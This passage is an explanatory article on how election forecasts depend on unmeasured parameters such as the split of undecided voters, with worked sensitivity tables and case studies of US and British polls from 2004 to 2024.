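# Reporting sensitivity ranges for forecasts that depend on unmeasured parameters

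## What does it mean for a forecast to depend on something nobody has measured?

A probabilistic forecast gives the chance of a future event, such as a candidate winning an election or a technology arriving before a given year. Forecasters compute that chance from data and assumptions, and some of the assumptions stand in for quantities that the available data do not determine. For instance, an October opinion poll shows how many people are undecided, but not whom they will choose in November. An unmeasured parameter is a quantity of this kind, which the forecast needs and whose value the forecaster must assume. The published probability can change a great deal with the value assumed. A sensitivity range reports the lowest and highest probability the forecast gives as the unmeasured parameter varies across its plausible range, meaning the values the forecaster can defend.

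Elections are convenient for studying this problem because the arithmetic is simple and the result arrives on a known date. Most people see an election forecast as a single probability, such as "a 69% chance of winning". Forecasters calculate that figure in several steps, and any of them can depend on an unmeasured parameter.

### From polls to a headline probability

Election forecasters start with vote shares. A pollster interviews a sample of people, weights the answers so that the sample resembles the electorate, and publishes a percentage for each candidate. The forecaster then pools many such polls, usually with other information. *Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling* (Han, Gelman and Vehtari, 2025) describes how this works in the model of US presidential elections that Gelman and others developed with *The Economist*.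 The model treats the number of Democratic supporters in each poll as a random draw. The expected number depends on public opinion that day, with corrections for the polling firm, the way it reached people (by telephone or online, for example) and the population it sampled. The model also includes a prior, which is a probability distribution representing what the forecaster believes about a quantity before seeing the data. The modellers build the prior for the Election Day result from economic growth, presidential approval and past results, which forecasters call the fundamentals.

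The margin is the difference between the two candidates' predicted shares. In a two-candidate race, a one-point shift in the vote from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two points. This factor of two matters when comparing forecasts, because some forecasters quote shares and others quote margins.

Any predicted margin will miss by some amount, so the forecaster puts an error distribution around it. This is usually a normal distribution, or bell curve, whose standard deviation is based on how far such predictions typically miss. The chance of winning is the share of the area under the curve that covers winning margins.

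On 1 September 2020 the *Economist* model predicted that Joe Biden would get 54% of the two-party vote and gave him an 87% chance of winning the presidency. In *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts*, Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020) reproduce the 87% from the 54% by assuming that his share had a standard deviation of 2 points and that he needed 51.7% of the national vote to win, because the state-by-state Electoral College put him at a disadvantage. His predicted share was 2.3 points, or 1.15 standard deviations, above that threshold, which gives a probability of 87.5%. Lowering the predicted share by half a point reduces the probability to 81.6%. Keeping the share at 54% but raising the standard deviation to 3 points reduces the probability to about 77%, by their calculation.

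People easily confuse a candidate's chance of winning with their share of the vote. A 60% chance of winning means the race is close to a tie, even though 60% of the vote would be a landslide, as Gelman and colleagues point out.

### Error that more polling removes, and error that it does not

Sampling error arises because a pollster questions only some people, and it shrinks as the sample grows. For a sample of N people, the conventional 95% margin of error on a candidate's share is 1.96 × √(0.25/N). Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, apply the formula to a *New York Times*/Siena College poll of 1,532 registered voters from the summer of 2024 and get about ±2.5 points. Four times as many interviews would halve the margin.

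The same poll had Donald Trump at 49% and Biden, then still the Democratic candidate, at 41%. The remaining 10% did not know or refused to answer. More interviews would have measured the size of that group more precisely, but would not have shown how its members were going to vote.

Dominitz and Manski put this into algebra for a related group, the people who never respond to the poll at all. Let r be the fraction of the population that responds and q the fraction that does not, and suppose that the pollster knows nothing about the preferences of the second group. The pollster's safest estimate is the midpoint of the results that remain possible. Its mean squared error (the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth) can be as large as

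¼ × (r²/N + q²).

The first term is sampling variance, which falls in proportion to 1/N. The second is the largest possible squared bias, which does not depend on N. The same algebra applies to undecided voters if q is their share and we ignore the poll's other defects. With 8% undecided and 1,000 decided respondents, the sampling term corresponds to an error of about 1.5 points of vote share, and the unmeasured term to an error of up to 4 points. With 100,000 decided respondents, the sampling error falls to about 0.15 points, while the maximum error from the unmeasured term remains 4 points.

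Averaging also doesn't remove shared polling error, which pushes most polls in the same direction, for instance because every firm has trouble reaching the same kind of voter. *Aiming your gatling guns in the wrong direction* (2025), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that polls overstated Republican support in 2012 and Democratic support in 2016, 2020 and 2024, and criticizes the "illusory precision of naive poll aggregation". According to Gelman (2025), in *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up*, errors that do not come from sampling roughly double a modern poll's stated margin of error. He quotes a calculation that the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight published a week before the 2024 election. The candidates were then within 4 points of each other in seven swing states. Trump would have won all seven if the polling error had matched that of 2020, and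 Kamala Harris would have won them all with a 4-point error the other way in every state. The polls were off by about 2 points, and Trump won all seven.

Forecasters can roughly estimate the typical size of shared polling error from past elections and widen the bell curve to match. The error's direction in the coming election is harder to estimate. The *Economist* model centres the error on zero, and Han and colleagues note that the current campaign's polls cannot show whether zero is right. The average shared error is therefore an unmeasured parameter too, although forecasters seldom present it as one.

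### A worked election

Suppose an average of polls gives candidate A 47% and candidate B 45%, with 8% undecided. An undecided voter here is a poll respondent whom the pollster expects to vote but who names no candidate. Bon, Ballard and Baffour (2017), in *Polling bias and undecided voter allocations*, use nearly the same definition and add that the group inevitably includes some people who have chosen but prefer not to say. Their figures show that 8% is high for the end of a US presidential campaign. In the last week before the vote, national polls averaged 2.7% undecided in 2004, 3.9% in 2008, 3.5% in 2012 and 5.1% in 2016.

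Suppose further that all the undecided people vote, and that they vote for A or for B. Call the fraction that goes to A s. Then A finishes with 47 + 8s per cent and B with 45 + 8(1 − s), which is 53 − 8s. Subtracting the second from the first gives A's margin:

margin = 16s − 6 points.

A loses by 6 points if every undecided voter goes to B and wins by 10 if every one goes to A. The margin is zero when 16s = 6, or s = 0.375. This is the break-even value, the parameter value at which the forecast's conclusion changes (here, which candidate is the favourite).

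We can turn margins into probabilities by assuming that the error on the margin is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4 points. This is equivalent to 2 points on a candidate's share, the figure in the Biden calculation. The candidate with more votes wins, with no Electoral College. For example, at s = 0.5, A's predicted margin is 2 points, half a standard deviation above zero, so A's probability of winning is 69%.

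| Fraction of undecided voters going to A (s) | Predicted result, A–B (%) | A's margin (points) | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.0–53.0 | −6.0 | 7% |
| 0.3 | 49.4–50.6 | −1.2 | 38% |
| 0.375 (break-even) | 50.0–50.0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 50.2–49.8 | +0.4 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 51.0–49.0 | +2.0 | 69% |
| 0.6 | 51.8–48.2 | +3.6 | 82% |
| 0.7 | 52.6–47.4 | +5.2 | 90% |
| 1 | 55.0–45.0 | +10.0 | 99% |

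This is a sensitivity table, which lists the forecast's output for several assumed values of s. Every row uses the same polls. A forecaster who publishes only "69%" has assumed s = 0.5, and the reader can't tell that another forecaster with the same polls and error distribution could have published 54% or 82%. If the forecaster can defend any value of s from 0.3 to 0.7, the sensitivity range is 38% to 90%, and which candidate is the favourite depends on the value chosen. The rows for s = 0 and s = 1 give the bounds, which are the lowest and highest results compatible with the data when the forecaster assumes nothing about the unmeasured part. The bounds on the predicted margin are −6 and +10 points.

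Leaving the undecided voters out of the calculation is still a choice about how they will split. If the forecaster drops them and rescales the rest to 100%, A has 47/92 of the vote, or 51.1%, and a chance of about 71%, the same result as giving A 51.1% of the undecided voters. Every such procedure is an allocation rule, which assigns undecided voters to candidates. Bon and colleagues object that a fixed rule keeps the uncertainty about these voters out of the final forecast.

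One advantage of the break-even value over the probabilities in the table is that it does not depend on the standard deviation. If a more cautious forecaster uses 6 points instead of 4, A's chance becomes 42% at s = 0.3, 63% at s = 0.5 and 81% at s = 0.7, so all three figures move towards 50%. At s = 0.375, A's chance is still 50%. Two people who disagree about how wrong polls tend to be can therefore still agree that A is the favourite if, and only if, A takes more than three-eighths of the undecided.

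How much the split of undecided voters matters depends on the lead and on how many of these voters there are. With a lead of L points and u per cent undecided, A's margin is L + u(2s − 1) and the break-even value is ½ − L/(2u). When the lead is larger than the undecided share, no split can change the favourite. When few voters are undecided, the range narrows. *55/45 is a really close race* (Silver, 2024) reports an average of national polls about four weeks before the 2024 election in which Harris and Trump together had 95.5%. Third parties typically took another 1 or 2 points, which left roughly 3% undecided. If u is 3 in the worked election and A still leads by 2 points, the break-even value falls to one-sixth, and A's chance rises only from 58% to 79% as s goes from 0.3 to 0.7.

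### Why a few votes move the probability so far

In the worked election, raising s from 0.3 to 0.4 moves 0.8% of the electorate from B to A and increases A's chance of winning by 16 percentage points. Raising s from 0.9 to 1 moves the same number of people but increases A's chance by only about 1 point.

The shape of the bell curve explains the difference. Changing the predicted margin shifts the curve across the line between losing and winning, and the probability of winning changes by the area that crosses. In a tied race the curve's peak is on that line, so even a small shift moves a large area across it, whereas when a candidate is far ahead only the thin tail crosses. At an exact tie, each point of margin changes the probability by about 0.4 divided by the standard deviation, or 10 percentage points if the standard deviation is 4.

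In November 2024, Gelman gave a rule of thumb for that year's presidential race that a change of about 0.4 points in predicted vote share moves the win probability by 10 points. If 51.6% of the two-party vote would have given Harris an even chance in the Electoral College, then 52% would have given her about a 60% chance. The rule implies a standard deviation of roughly 1.6 points on the vote share. This is a little smaller than the 2 points in the worked election, where a 0.4-point change near the tie moves the win probability by 8 points. With 8% of voters undecided, 0.4 points of share is one undecided voter in twenty, and nobody can forecast vote share that precisely. Gelman and colleagues thought even half a point was too precise to claim, and they concluded that the last digit of a win probability such as 87% carries no information.

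Silver reported an even steeper response. In his model, Harris had a 28% chance of winning if she led the national popular vote by 2 to 3 points, and a 59% chance if she led by 3 to 4. He compared this to a basketball game with two minutes left, in which a team that is one point behind and has the ball wins 45% of the time, and 69% of the time once it has made two free throws.

A point of margin is half a point of share, which by Gelman's rule would change the probability by 12 or 13 points, well short of Silver's 31. The difference probably arises because Silver's figures seem to take the popular-vote lead as given, leaving uncertain only how a national lead translates into states won. Gelman's rule also allows for error in the predicted vote itself. With less error, the bell curve is narrower and taller, so the same shift in vote share near a tie changes the probability more. If forecasters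 improve their polls and shrink every other source of error, a headline probability near 50% therefore becomes more sensitive to the parameter they still cannot measure.

Not knowing how undecided voters will split has little effect on the forecast when the race isn't close. If A leads by 10 points, with 8% undecided and a standard deviation of 4 as before, A's chance of winning rises from 96% to over 99% as s goes from 0.3 to 0.7. With a lead of 2 points, it rose from 38% to 90%, though the forecaster knew just as little about the undecided voters.

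### Values and forms

Modellers in several fields distinguish doubt about the numbers in a model from doubt about its form. *The use of mathematical modeling studies for evidence synthesis and guideline development*, a glossary for health researchers, defines parameter uncertainty as doubt about model values whose true size is unknown "because of measurement error or an absence of evidence". Structural uncertainty is doubt about how well the model's form captures the key features of the real system. *The state of macro-energy systems research*, a review of large energy models, gives an example of each. The price of a solar panel is a parameter, while the shape of the function describing consumer preferences is part of the structure. The review finds that energy modellers have historically given structure less attention.

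An unmeasured parameter is a case of what the glossary calls "absence of evidence". In the worked election, s is the clear example. The standard deviation of 4 points is also a parameter, but it has better support because forecasters can compare past polls with past results. The structure consists of the assumptions that the table never varies: that all undecided people vote, that none of them picks a third candidate, that errors follow a bell curve, and that the polling error is unrelated to how the undecided split.

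That last assumption could easily fail. Whatever leads pollsters to miss some of A's supporters might also lead other supporters to call themselves undecided. Suppose, for illustration, that the polls understate A's margin by 2 points whenever s is 0.7 and overstate it by 2 points whenever s is 0.3. A's chance is then 96% in the first case and 21% in the second, compared with 90% and 38% in the table. A sensitivity table computed under one model structure omits this uncertainty, however many rows it has.

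Uncertainty about a parameter and uncertainty about a model's structure need different checks. For a parameter, the forecaster runs the same model over a range of values, which is sensitivity analysis. The glossary calls it one-way when a single parameter varies, as in the table above, and multi-way when several vary at once. It also separates deterministic analysis, which uses a limited number of chosen values, from probabilistic analysis, in which the analyst gives each parameter a probability distribution and draws values from it at random. For structure, the forecaster has to compare models of different form. Han and colleagues also use the term scenario analysis for asking how a forecast would change under hypothetical conditions, such as a surprising new poll.

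In working models, value and form can be hard to tell apart. The *Economist* model depends on how strongly the states move together, and its builders mix two patterns: in one, demographically similar states move together, and in the other, all states move alike. They give the first pattern a weight of three-quarters, which Han and colleagues describe as a rule-of-thumb choice that nobody had systematically validated. When Han and colleagues reran the 2016 election with weights of 0.51 and 0.99, the spread of simulated Electoral College results changed markedly. The weight is a single number and can be treated the same way as s, but it also determines whether the simulated country votes as one block or as many.

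## How do pollsters and forecasters divide up undecided voters, and how well has it worked?

Most pollsters publish figures that add up to 100%, so they must decide how to handle respondents who name no candidate. Forecasters face the same choice when they average polls that list an undecided group. An allocation rule sets s, the fraction of undecided voters who go to candidate A, to a single value.

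The cost of a wrong rule depends on the size of the group as well as on how wrong the rule is. Suppose u per cent of voters are undecided, the rule gives A a fraction s₀ of them, and the true fraction turns out to be s. The published margin is then off by

2u × (s − s₀) points.

A pollster who assumes that undecided voters will split evenly understates A's margin by 2 points if 5% of voters are undecided and 70% of them choose A. The same assumption causes no error if 15% are undecided and they do split evenly. American polls in 2016 resemble the first example, and British polls in 2015 resemble the second.

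### The rules in common use

The simplest rule is to drop undecided voters, which assumes that they will split in the same proportions as the people who have decided. Another rule is to split them evenly between the two main candidates. A forecaster who works only with the margin between two candidates implicitly assumes an even split, because adding the same amount to both sides leaves the margin unchanged. Bon and colleagues describe these two rules as the most common.

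Dropping undecided voters and splitting them evenly give nearly the same lead in a close race like the worked election, but the results differ more in lopsided races. If A leads 60% to 30% with 10% undecided, dropping the undecided voters, which is equivalent to splitting them in proportion to each candidate's support, gives A a 33-point lead, while splitting them evenly gives 30. A forecast built on two-party vote shares, such as the *Economist* model, uses the proportional split unless its builders add a separate step for undecided voters.

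Neither rule uses any information about the undecided voters themselves, but pollsters can get some by asking a follow-up question. Telephone interviewers usually ask respondents who name no candidate which one they lean towards, which British pollsters call a squeeze question. *An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the United States* (Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2017), commissioned by the American Association for Public Opinion Research, reports that on average 4.3% of respondents gave no preference in live telephone polls, compared with 8.5% in online polls, where follow-up questions are less common. The number of undecided voters therefore depends partly on the questionnaire. Pollsters who ask a squeeze question have to assume that an answer given under pressure predicts the vote, and they still need another rule for people who won't answer. Some surveys let respondents name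 several parties instead.

Other rules predict the vote from something else the respondent has said. Sturgis, Baker and colleagues (2016), in *Report of the Inquiry into the 2015 British general election opinion polls*, list the formulas that five companies used that year for people who didn't know or refused to say:

- Survation counted each of them as 0.3 of a vote for the party they had supported in 2010.
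- ICM returned half of them to their 2010 party and dropped the other half.
- ComRes and Panelbase assigned them to the party they identified with, if they had one.
- Ipsos MORI divided them up like the decided respondents who read the same mix of newspapers.

The pollsters did not explain why undecided voters should follow these patterns, and the inquiry called the procedures "ad hoc". Past vote was also becoming a weaker guide. In the British Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, 38% of voters switched party between 2010 and 2015.

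Pollsters had little evidence for choosing among these rules. Bon and colleagues cite one study in which allocating undecided voters did not make polls more accurate, and another in which leaving them out was the least effective method.

### Gallup's judgement in 2004

George Gallup began allocating undecided voters with his first election prediction, in 1936, to persuade a sceptical public that polling worked. His company was still doing it in 2004, and Moore explains that year's calculation in *Behind the Final Prediction*. Gallup's last poll had George W. Bush at 49% and John Kerry at 47% among likely voters, with 1% for other candidates and 3% undecided. The published prediction was 49% each for Bush and Kerry, with 2% for others.

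Gallup mostly followed an old rule of thumb that undecided voters tend to vote against the incumbent, on the theory that people a president has not won over after four years in office and a campaign will almost surely vote for someone else. It made an exception for people who had already voted but refused to say for whom. They were 5% of early voters, who made up a quarter of likely voters. Gallup assumed that they had voted like the other early voters, who favoured Bush by 49% to 45%. It assigned everyone else without a stated preference to Kerry or a minor candidate. After rounding, Kerry gained 2 points, the minor candidates gained 1 and Bush gained nothing.

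Bush won the popular vote by 50.7% to 48.3%. If Gallup had dropped the undecided voters, it would have published 50.5% to 48.5%. Some of that accuracy would have been luck, since a single poll has a sampling error of a few points. But the rule of thumb erased a 2-point lead that could survive almost any plausible split of the 3% who were undecided. Bush stayed ahead if he took more than one in six of them.

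The theory may have been right about the direction, but Gallup mistakenly treated a tendency as a near-certainty. John Sides, a political scientist, mentions an analysis of exit polls, which are surveys of people leaving polling stations. It found that voters who decided in the last week were more likely to choose the challenger in both 1996 and 2004.

### A statistical prediction in 2012

Sides rejected the incumbent rule as a general claim and tried a more systematic method for the 2012 contest between Barack Obama and Mitt Romney. His article appeared on the polling company YouGov's website (2012) and in Washington Monthly (2012). He pooled three YouGov polls with 3,000 respondents, of whom 195 (6.5%) were undecided. He used the decided respondents to estimate how vote choice depended on party identification, approval of Obama, and the difference between a person's feelings about the two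 candidates. He then applied these estimates to the undecided respondents' answers to the same questions.

The model predicted that 50.1% of the undecided respondents would choose Obama and 49.9% Romney, with a 95% confidence interval for Obama of 44% to 56%. Among those who had already voted or said they definitely would, it predicted a 56% to 44% split for Romney. Even if they were the only undecided respondents who voted, Romney would gain less than half a point of margin nationally.

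The method assumes that undecided voters give party, approval and personal feelings the same weight as decided voters do. Sides acknowledged that this could be wrong, but said that estimating the preferences of people who have not expressed any requires some such assumption. The polls cannot be used to test this assumption because they contain no votes from undecided respondents. The model reproduced 99% of decided voters' choices, but that is weak support. A person who likes Obama, approves of his work and identifies as a Democrat is easy to classify. People who stay undecided are likely to be those whose answers conflict or who care more about something outside the model.

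The confidence interval describes how precisely the model estimates the split if the assumption holds, so it does not cover this risk. Moving Obama's share of undecided voters from 44% to 56% changes his national margin by about 1.6 points. If undecided voters had broken two to one for either candidate, a split outside the interval, the margin would have differed by 2.2 points from the result under an even split.

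### The rules of 2016

By 2016 several websites were publishing probabilities computed from hundreds of polls, each handling undecided voters in its own way. Bon and colleagues report three of these methods. FiveThirtyEight split undecided voters evenly between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. The Princeton Election Consortium did so implicitly by using only the margin between the two candidates. The *Huffington Post* assumed that one third would not vote and another third would follow the national trend towards either candidate, and it used the last third to increase the margin of error in each state. FiveThirtyEight and Princeton reached very different probabilities despite using the same even split, mainly because Princeton assumed a much smaller polling error.

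Drew Linzer, who ran the forecasting site Votamatic, gave Trump a 12% chance of winning. He had warned before the vote that unusually many people were undecided or backing minor candidates. Votamatic's post-mortem, *The forecasts were wrong. Trump won. What happened?* (2016), puts this group at up to 12% of voters. Linzer thought they were disproportionately young white voters who would otherwise lean towards Clinton. He conceded that most forecasts, including his own, should have included more uncertainty because these voters might move mostly to one candidate late in the race.

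The website Election Analytics let readers choose how to divide undecided voters. An article in Communications of the ACM (2016) by Sheldon Jacobson, Jason Sauppe and Steven Rigdon describes its seven options, which ranged from very strongly Democratic to very strongly Republican. Readers could combine each option with a race of two, three or four candidates, for a total of 21 forecasts. With four candidates and a neutral split, Clinton had a 99.2% chance of winning. Trump was the favourite in only one forecast, the two-candidate race with the most Republican split, where his chance was 78%.

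The state polls suggest why a different split did not make him the favourite more often. The table below combines the article's poll averages for the last eight days before the vote with exit-poll figures from Kennedy and colleagues. The break-even values assume the polls were otherwise accurate.

| State | Undecided in polls | Trump's margin in polls (points) | Break-even value for Trump | Trump's actual margin (points) | Trump's gain from late deciders, exit poll (points) |
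|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 3.4% | +0.3 | 45% | +1.2 | 2.0 |
| Michigan | 4.5% | −3.5 | 89% | +0.2 | 1.4 |
| Pennsylvania | 3.3% | −1.7 | 76% | +0.7 | 2.3 |
| Wisconsin | 7.2% | −7.2 | 100% | +0.8 | 4.3 |

Even if every undecided voter in Wisconsin had chosen Trump, he would only have tied, but he won. Clinton also finished more than a point below her share in the polls, which undecided voters alone cannot explain. Some people who had named another candidate must have changed their minds or stayed at home, or else the polls missed some of Trump's supporters.

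### How the undecided voters of 2016 broke

Kennedy and colleagues calculated the last column of the table by comparing voters who said they had decided in the final week with those who had decided earlier. In Wisconsin, 14% of voters were late deciders, and they chose Trump by 59% to 30%. Those who decided earlier preferred Clinton by 2 points. Late deciders therefore moved the state's margin by 4.3 points, a little over half of the polls' 8-point miss. If late deciders had split evenly, Clinton might have won Wisconsin and Florida, but probably not Michigan or Pennsylvania. Nationally, late deciders favored Trump by only 45% to 42%, which shifted the margin by 0.8 points.

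Late deciders are not quite the same people as the undecided. In Wisconsin, there were twice as many late deciders as polls had recorded as undecided, so many of them had probably named a candidate earlier and then switched. Exit polls also rely on voters remembering when they decided, and Sides avoided this kind of evidence in 2012 because he didn't trust voters to know.

A callback study avoids the memory problem by interviewing the same people before and after the election. The non-partisan Pew Research Center interviewed 1,254 voters this way in 2016. Among those who had given no preference beforehand, even when asked which way they leaned, Trump beat Clinton by two to one. This is the most direct measurement of s for this election, but it is based on roughly 18 Trump voters and 9 Clinton voters.

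A larger group, 11% of the study's respondents, gave different answers before and after the vote. They include undecided people who chose a candidate and supporters of one candidate who switched to another. In 2016 they backed Trump by 16 points, a wider margin than in Pew's earlier studies. The same kind of voter favoured the Republican by 7 points in 2000 and by 2 in 2012, and the Democrat by 1 in both 2004 and 2008.

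Callbacks cannot show whether a respondent was really undecided in October or was hiding support for Trump. The distinction hardly matters to a forecaster, since both kinds of respondent give the same answer and then vote for the same candidate. Kennedy and colleagues also looked for hidden support by checking whether polls with more undecided respondents and refusals recorded less support for Trump. They found no such link after allowing for differences in method.

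### Bon, Ballard and Baffour's estimate

Bon and colleagues tried to measure the effect of undecided voters using 1,905 state polls from the last 35 days of the 2004, 2008, 2012 and 2016 campaigns. The polls covered 129 state races, each with at least five polls. They compared the polls with the election results to see how far the polls had missed and whether the misses were related to the number of undecided voters.

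Their model works with the Republican share of the two-party vote on a logit scale, which is the logarithm of the odds. Leaving out the subscripts, it is

logit(p) = logit(v) + α + βt − γu + κ.

Here p is the share that a poll is expected to show, and v is the actual result. α is the polls' remaining bias in that state on Election Day, and βt lets the bias change with the time t still to go. κ is the polling firm's habitual lean, which the model estimates for 39 firms. γu is the part attributed to undecided voters, where u is their share in the state on Election Day and γ is the strength of the effect. Undecided voters split in proportion to everyone else if γ is zero, but if it is positive, they favour the Republican more than decided voters do, and the polls understate the Republican vote. A second equation estimates u from all the polls in a state, because a single poll measures it imprecisely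 and the undecided share changes during the campaign.

The model's estimates of bias, averaged over states and ignoring direction, are as follows.

| Election | Undecided on Election Day | Polling bias from all sources (points of share) | Bias attributed to undecided voters (points of share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 3.3% | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 2008 | 3.8% | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 2012 | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 2016 | 5.5% | 2.6 | 2.1 |

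These are points of two-party share, so the 2.1 points for 2016 equal about 4 points of margin. The components can have opposite signs and need not add up to the total. Without the undecided term, the Election Day bias in 2016 falls to 1.1 points, about the same as in earlier years. Neither a proportional split nor an even one would have worked well that year. When Bon and colleagues started from an even split instead of a proportional one, the 2.1 points rose slightly, to 2.3.

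The direction of the effect also changed between elections. In 2012 undecided voters seem to have favoured Obama in strongly Republican states, whereas in 2016 they favoured Trump. A pollster who built in a Democratic lean based on 2012 would have done worse in 2016 than one who split undecided voters evenly. Bon and colleagues recommend that pollsters always publish the undecided share and that forecasters let the split vary at random.

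### Can the model separate undecided voters from other errors?

The separation is weaker than it looks in the table. The model uses one value of γ for each of twelve groups rather than a separate value for each state. The groups are formed from the four election years and three kinds of state: those the Republican won by more than 6 points, those the Democrat won by more than 6, and the closer ones. Because every state has some undecided voters, the undecided term can absorb much of the error when all the polls in a group miss in the same direction for a different reason. The state-level bias α can absorb it too, but the model's prior pulls α towards an average common to all four years.

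One rival cause of this kind in 2016 was the overrepresentation of college graduates in polls. Graduates are more likely to answer polls, and that year they were more likely to support Clinton. Kennedy and colleagues report that many state polls did not correct for this overrepresentation. Bon and colleagues wanted to include it in their model but couldn't, because polling firms disclose too little about their methods. Bon and colleagues describe their results as associational.

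The undecided term also seems to have picked up other errors. Bon and colleagues attribute up to about 4 points of share to undecided voters in some states in 2016, with the strongest effect in states that Clinton won comfortably. Suppose Trump had 40% of decided voters in such a state, and the average 5.5% of voters were undecided. Dropping the undecided voters implicitly gives him 40% of them. If all of them had chosen him, his share would have risen by 60% of 5.5, or 3.3 points. An effect of 4 points would require at least about 6.7% of voters to be undecided.

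The estimate for close states is more believable. The model's estimate of γ is 1.08, with a 95% interval from 0.40 to 1.75. Near a tie, one unit on the logit scale equals about 25 points of share, so this estimate implies that Trump took roughly 77% of undecided voters in these states, with a range of 60% to 94%. Pew's callback study points to 67%. In the exit poll, Trump's two-party share among late deciders ranged from 56% in Michigan to 66% in Wisconsin.

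In all three sources, undecided voters in the decisive states favoured Trump, but how strongly they did so differs. With 5.5% undecided, a two-to-one break raises Trump's share by 0.9 points compared with an even split, and the model's 77% raises it by 1.5. The 2.1-point figure is an average over all states, including those where the arithmetic looks doubtful, and probably overstates the contribution of undecided voters alone.

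### Britain in 2015

British polls before the 2015 general election had more undecided respondents than American polls in 2016, yet undecided voters mattered much less. The final polls showed the Conservatives and Labour tied at 34%, but the Conservatives won by 37.8% to 31.2%. The share of respondents who said they didn't know or refused to answer averaged 14%, and ranged from 8% at one company to 24% at two others.

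Sturgis and colleagues tested whether these people and voters who changed party had moved to the Conservatives after the final polls. Five companies had interviewed some of their respondents again after the election. Among people who took part both times, the Conservative lead grew by an average of 1.8 points, or 0.6 points with larger surveys given more weight. When they used only people from the final polls, the lead shrank by 0.4 points. They concluded that late movement explained at most about one point of the polls' error, which was more than six points.

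The allocation rules had little effect either. Squeeze questions reduced the number of people without a preference by between half and four-fifths, but did not change the gap between the two parties, because the respondents who then named a party split much like everyone else. Reassigning people by past vote, party identification or the newspaper they read changed the Conservative lead by 1 point at most. ICM reported a 2-point change, but the inquiry could not reproduce it because ICM had made the adjustment by hand.

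The main cause was that the samples contained too many Labour supporters and too few Conservatives. This also limits what the second interviews can show, since they recorded only how undecided people in the samples went on to vote, and those the pollsters never reached may have behaved differently. Still, the inquiry had the raw data from all nine members of the British Polling Council, and nothing in them suggests that a better allocation rule would have prevented the error. The 2015 election does not establish a general pattern, because inquiries into the British polling failures of 1970 and 1992 gave late movement a prominent role.

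### Britain in 2024

Before the 2024 general election, the way pollsters treated undecided voters changed Labour's published lead by several points. The Conservatives had lost much of their support since winning the 2019 election, but many of their former voters had not settled on another party. Almost one in five people who had voted Conservative in 2019 told YouGov that they were undecided, compared with 8% of Labour's 2019 voters. Patrick Flynn, of the polling company Focaldata, compared the latest poll from each company. Companies that dropped undecided respondents had Labour ahead by 45% to 22% on average, a lead of 23 points. For companies that made some adjustment, the lead was 17 points, at 42% to 25%.

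A similar gap appeared during the campaign. Prospect's *What do all the polls mean* averaged at least four polls from each of 14 companies. JL Partners, Opinium and More in Common, which all adjusted for undecided voters, reported average leads of 16 to 18 points. Five other companies averaged 24. YouGov left undecided voters out of its regular polls for *The Times*, but in a separate poll for the *Daily Telegraph* it estimated which of them would vote and for whom. That poll, which also used a more elaborate model of turnout, put Labour's lead at 13.5 points, according to Prospect's *Election Countdown*.

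Figures from the research and polling organisation More in Common show why the rules diverged. *General Election 2024* (More in Common, 2024) reports that 37% of undecided voters had backed the Conservatives in 2019 and only 9% had backed Labour. When pressed, 19% said they would vote Conservative and 21% Labour, and most of the others still didn't know. An earlier note on the organisation's methods (More in Common, 2023) reported that 11% of likely voters were undecided.

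We can combine these figures to see how each rule changes a 23-point Labour lead among decided voters. The figures come from different polls, so the results are only illustrative. The calculation assumes that all of the 11% vote and that those not assigned to either party do not affect the gap between the two.

| Rule for the 11% undecided | Labour's lead among them (points) | Labour's overall lead (points) |
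|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 23 | 23.0 |
| Follow their answers to the squeeze question | 2 | 20.7 |
| Split them evenly | 0 | 20.5 |
| Return them to their 2019 party | −28 | 17.4 |

Dropping undecided voters was the least neutral choice in this election because it assumed that they would prefer Labour by two to one, even though many were former Conservatives. Assigning them all to the party they previously voted for produces about the same lead as the average of the polling companies that adjusted for undecided voters.

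More in Common also adopted a statistical model similar to the one Sides used in 2012. The model predicted an undecided person's vote from the stated preferences of people with the same age, type of area and past vote. More in Common reported that this and other changes, applied to the same poll, added 2 points to the Conservatives and took 2 from Labour. Because the respondents were the same, the 4-point drop in Labour's lead came entirely from the changes in method. The comparison between companies is harder to interpret, because they also differed in how they found respondents and predicted turnout.

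Labour won by about 10 points. The companies that adjusted had been closer to that result on average during the campaign, and More in Common's *General Election 2024* review lists JL Partners and YouGov, which had both tried new methods, among the most accurate. The newsletter The Week in Polls drew a different conclusion from the first post-mortems, judging that how pollsters treated undecided voters was not a major reason why some did better than others.

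Both accounts can be true, because undecided voters could explain only part of the error. With 11% of voters undecided, the Conservatives would have had to lead by about 95 points among them for that group alone to cut a 23-point lead among decided voters to a 10-point win.

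## What can a poll tell us without assuming how undecided voters will split?

Instead of assuming a split, a pollster can report two bounds, calculated by giving every undecided voter first to one side and then to the other. If the poll is otherwise accurate, the true figure lies between these bounds.

In the 2024 *New York Times*/Siena College poll, Trump led Biden 49% to 41%, with 10% undecided. If all the undecided voters went to Trump, he would lead 59% to 41%. If they all went to Biden, Trump would trail 49% to 51%. Trump's margin was therefore between −2 and +18 points. This range is twice as wide as the undecided share, whatever the lead.

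In this case, the bounds nearly settle who was ahead, because Biden would have needed more than nine in ten undecided voters to lead. The bounds don't cover other errors in the poll, which is why Trump could win Wisconsin in 2016 even though the upper bound on his margin was zero.

Econometricians call this approach partial identification. A quantity is partially identified when the data and the assumptions narrow it to an interval but not a single value. Dominitz and Manski trace the literature to the late 1980s, and Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, wrote much of it. His "law of decreasing credibility" holds that conclusions become less believable as the assumptions behind them get stronger. In the *Times*/Siena poll, assuming that the undecided will split evenly gives Trump a lead of exactly 8 points. Assuming only that he will take between 30% and 70% of them gives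 a lead of 4 to 12 points, and assuming nothing about the split gives −2 to 18. The poll is consistent with all three answers, so the extra precision of the first comes entirely from the assumption.

### Asking undecided voters what they have ruled out

Bounds are narrower if the poll records which options undecided voters have already rejected. This matters most in countries with several large parties, where an undecided voter might be choosing between two left-wing parties or two right-wing ones. In *Consideration Set Sampling to Analyze Undecided Respondents*, Kreiss and Augustin (2023) argue that one extra question can capture this information.

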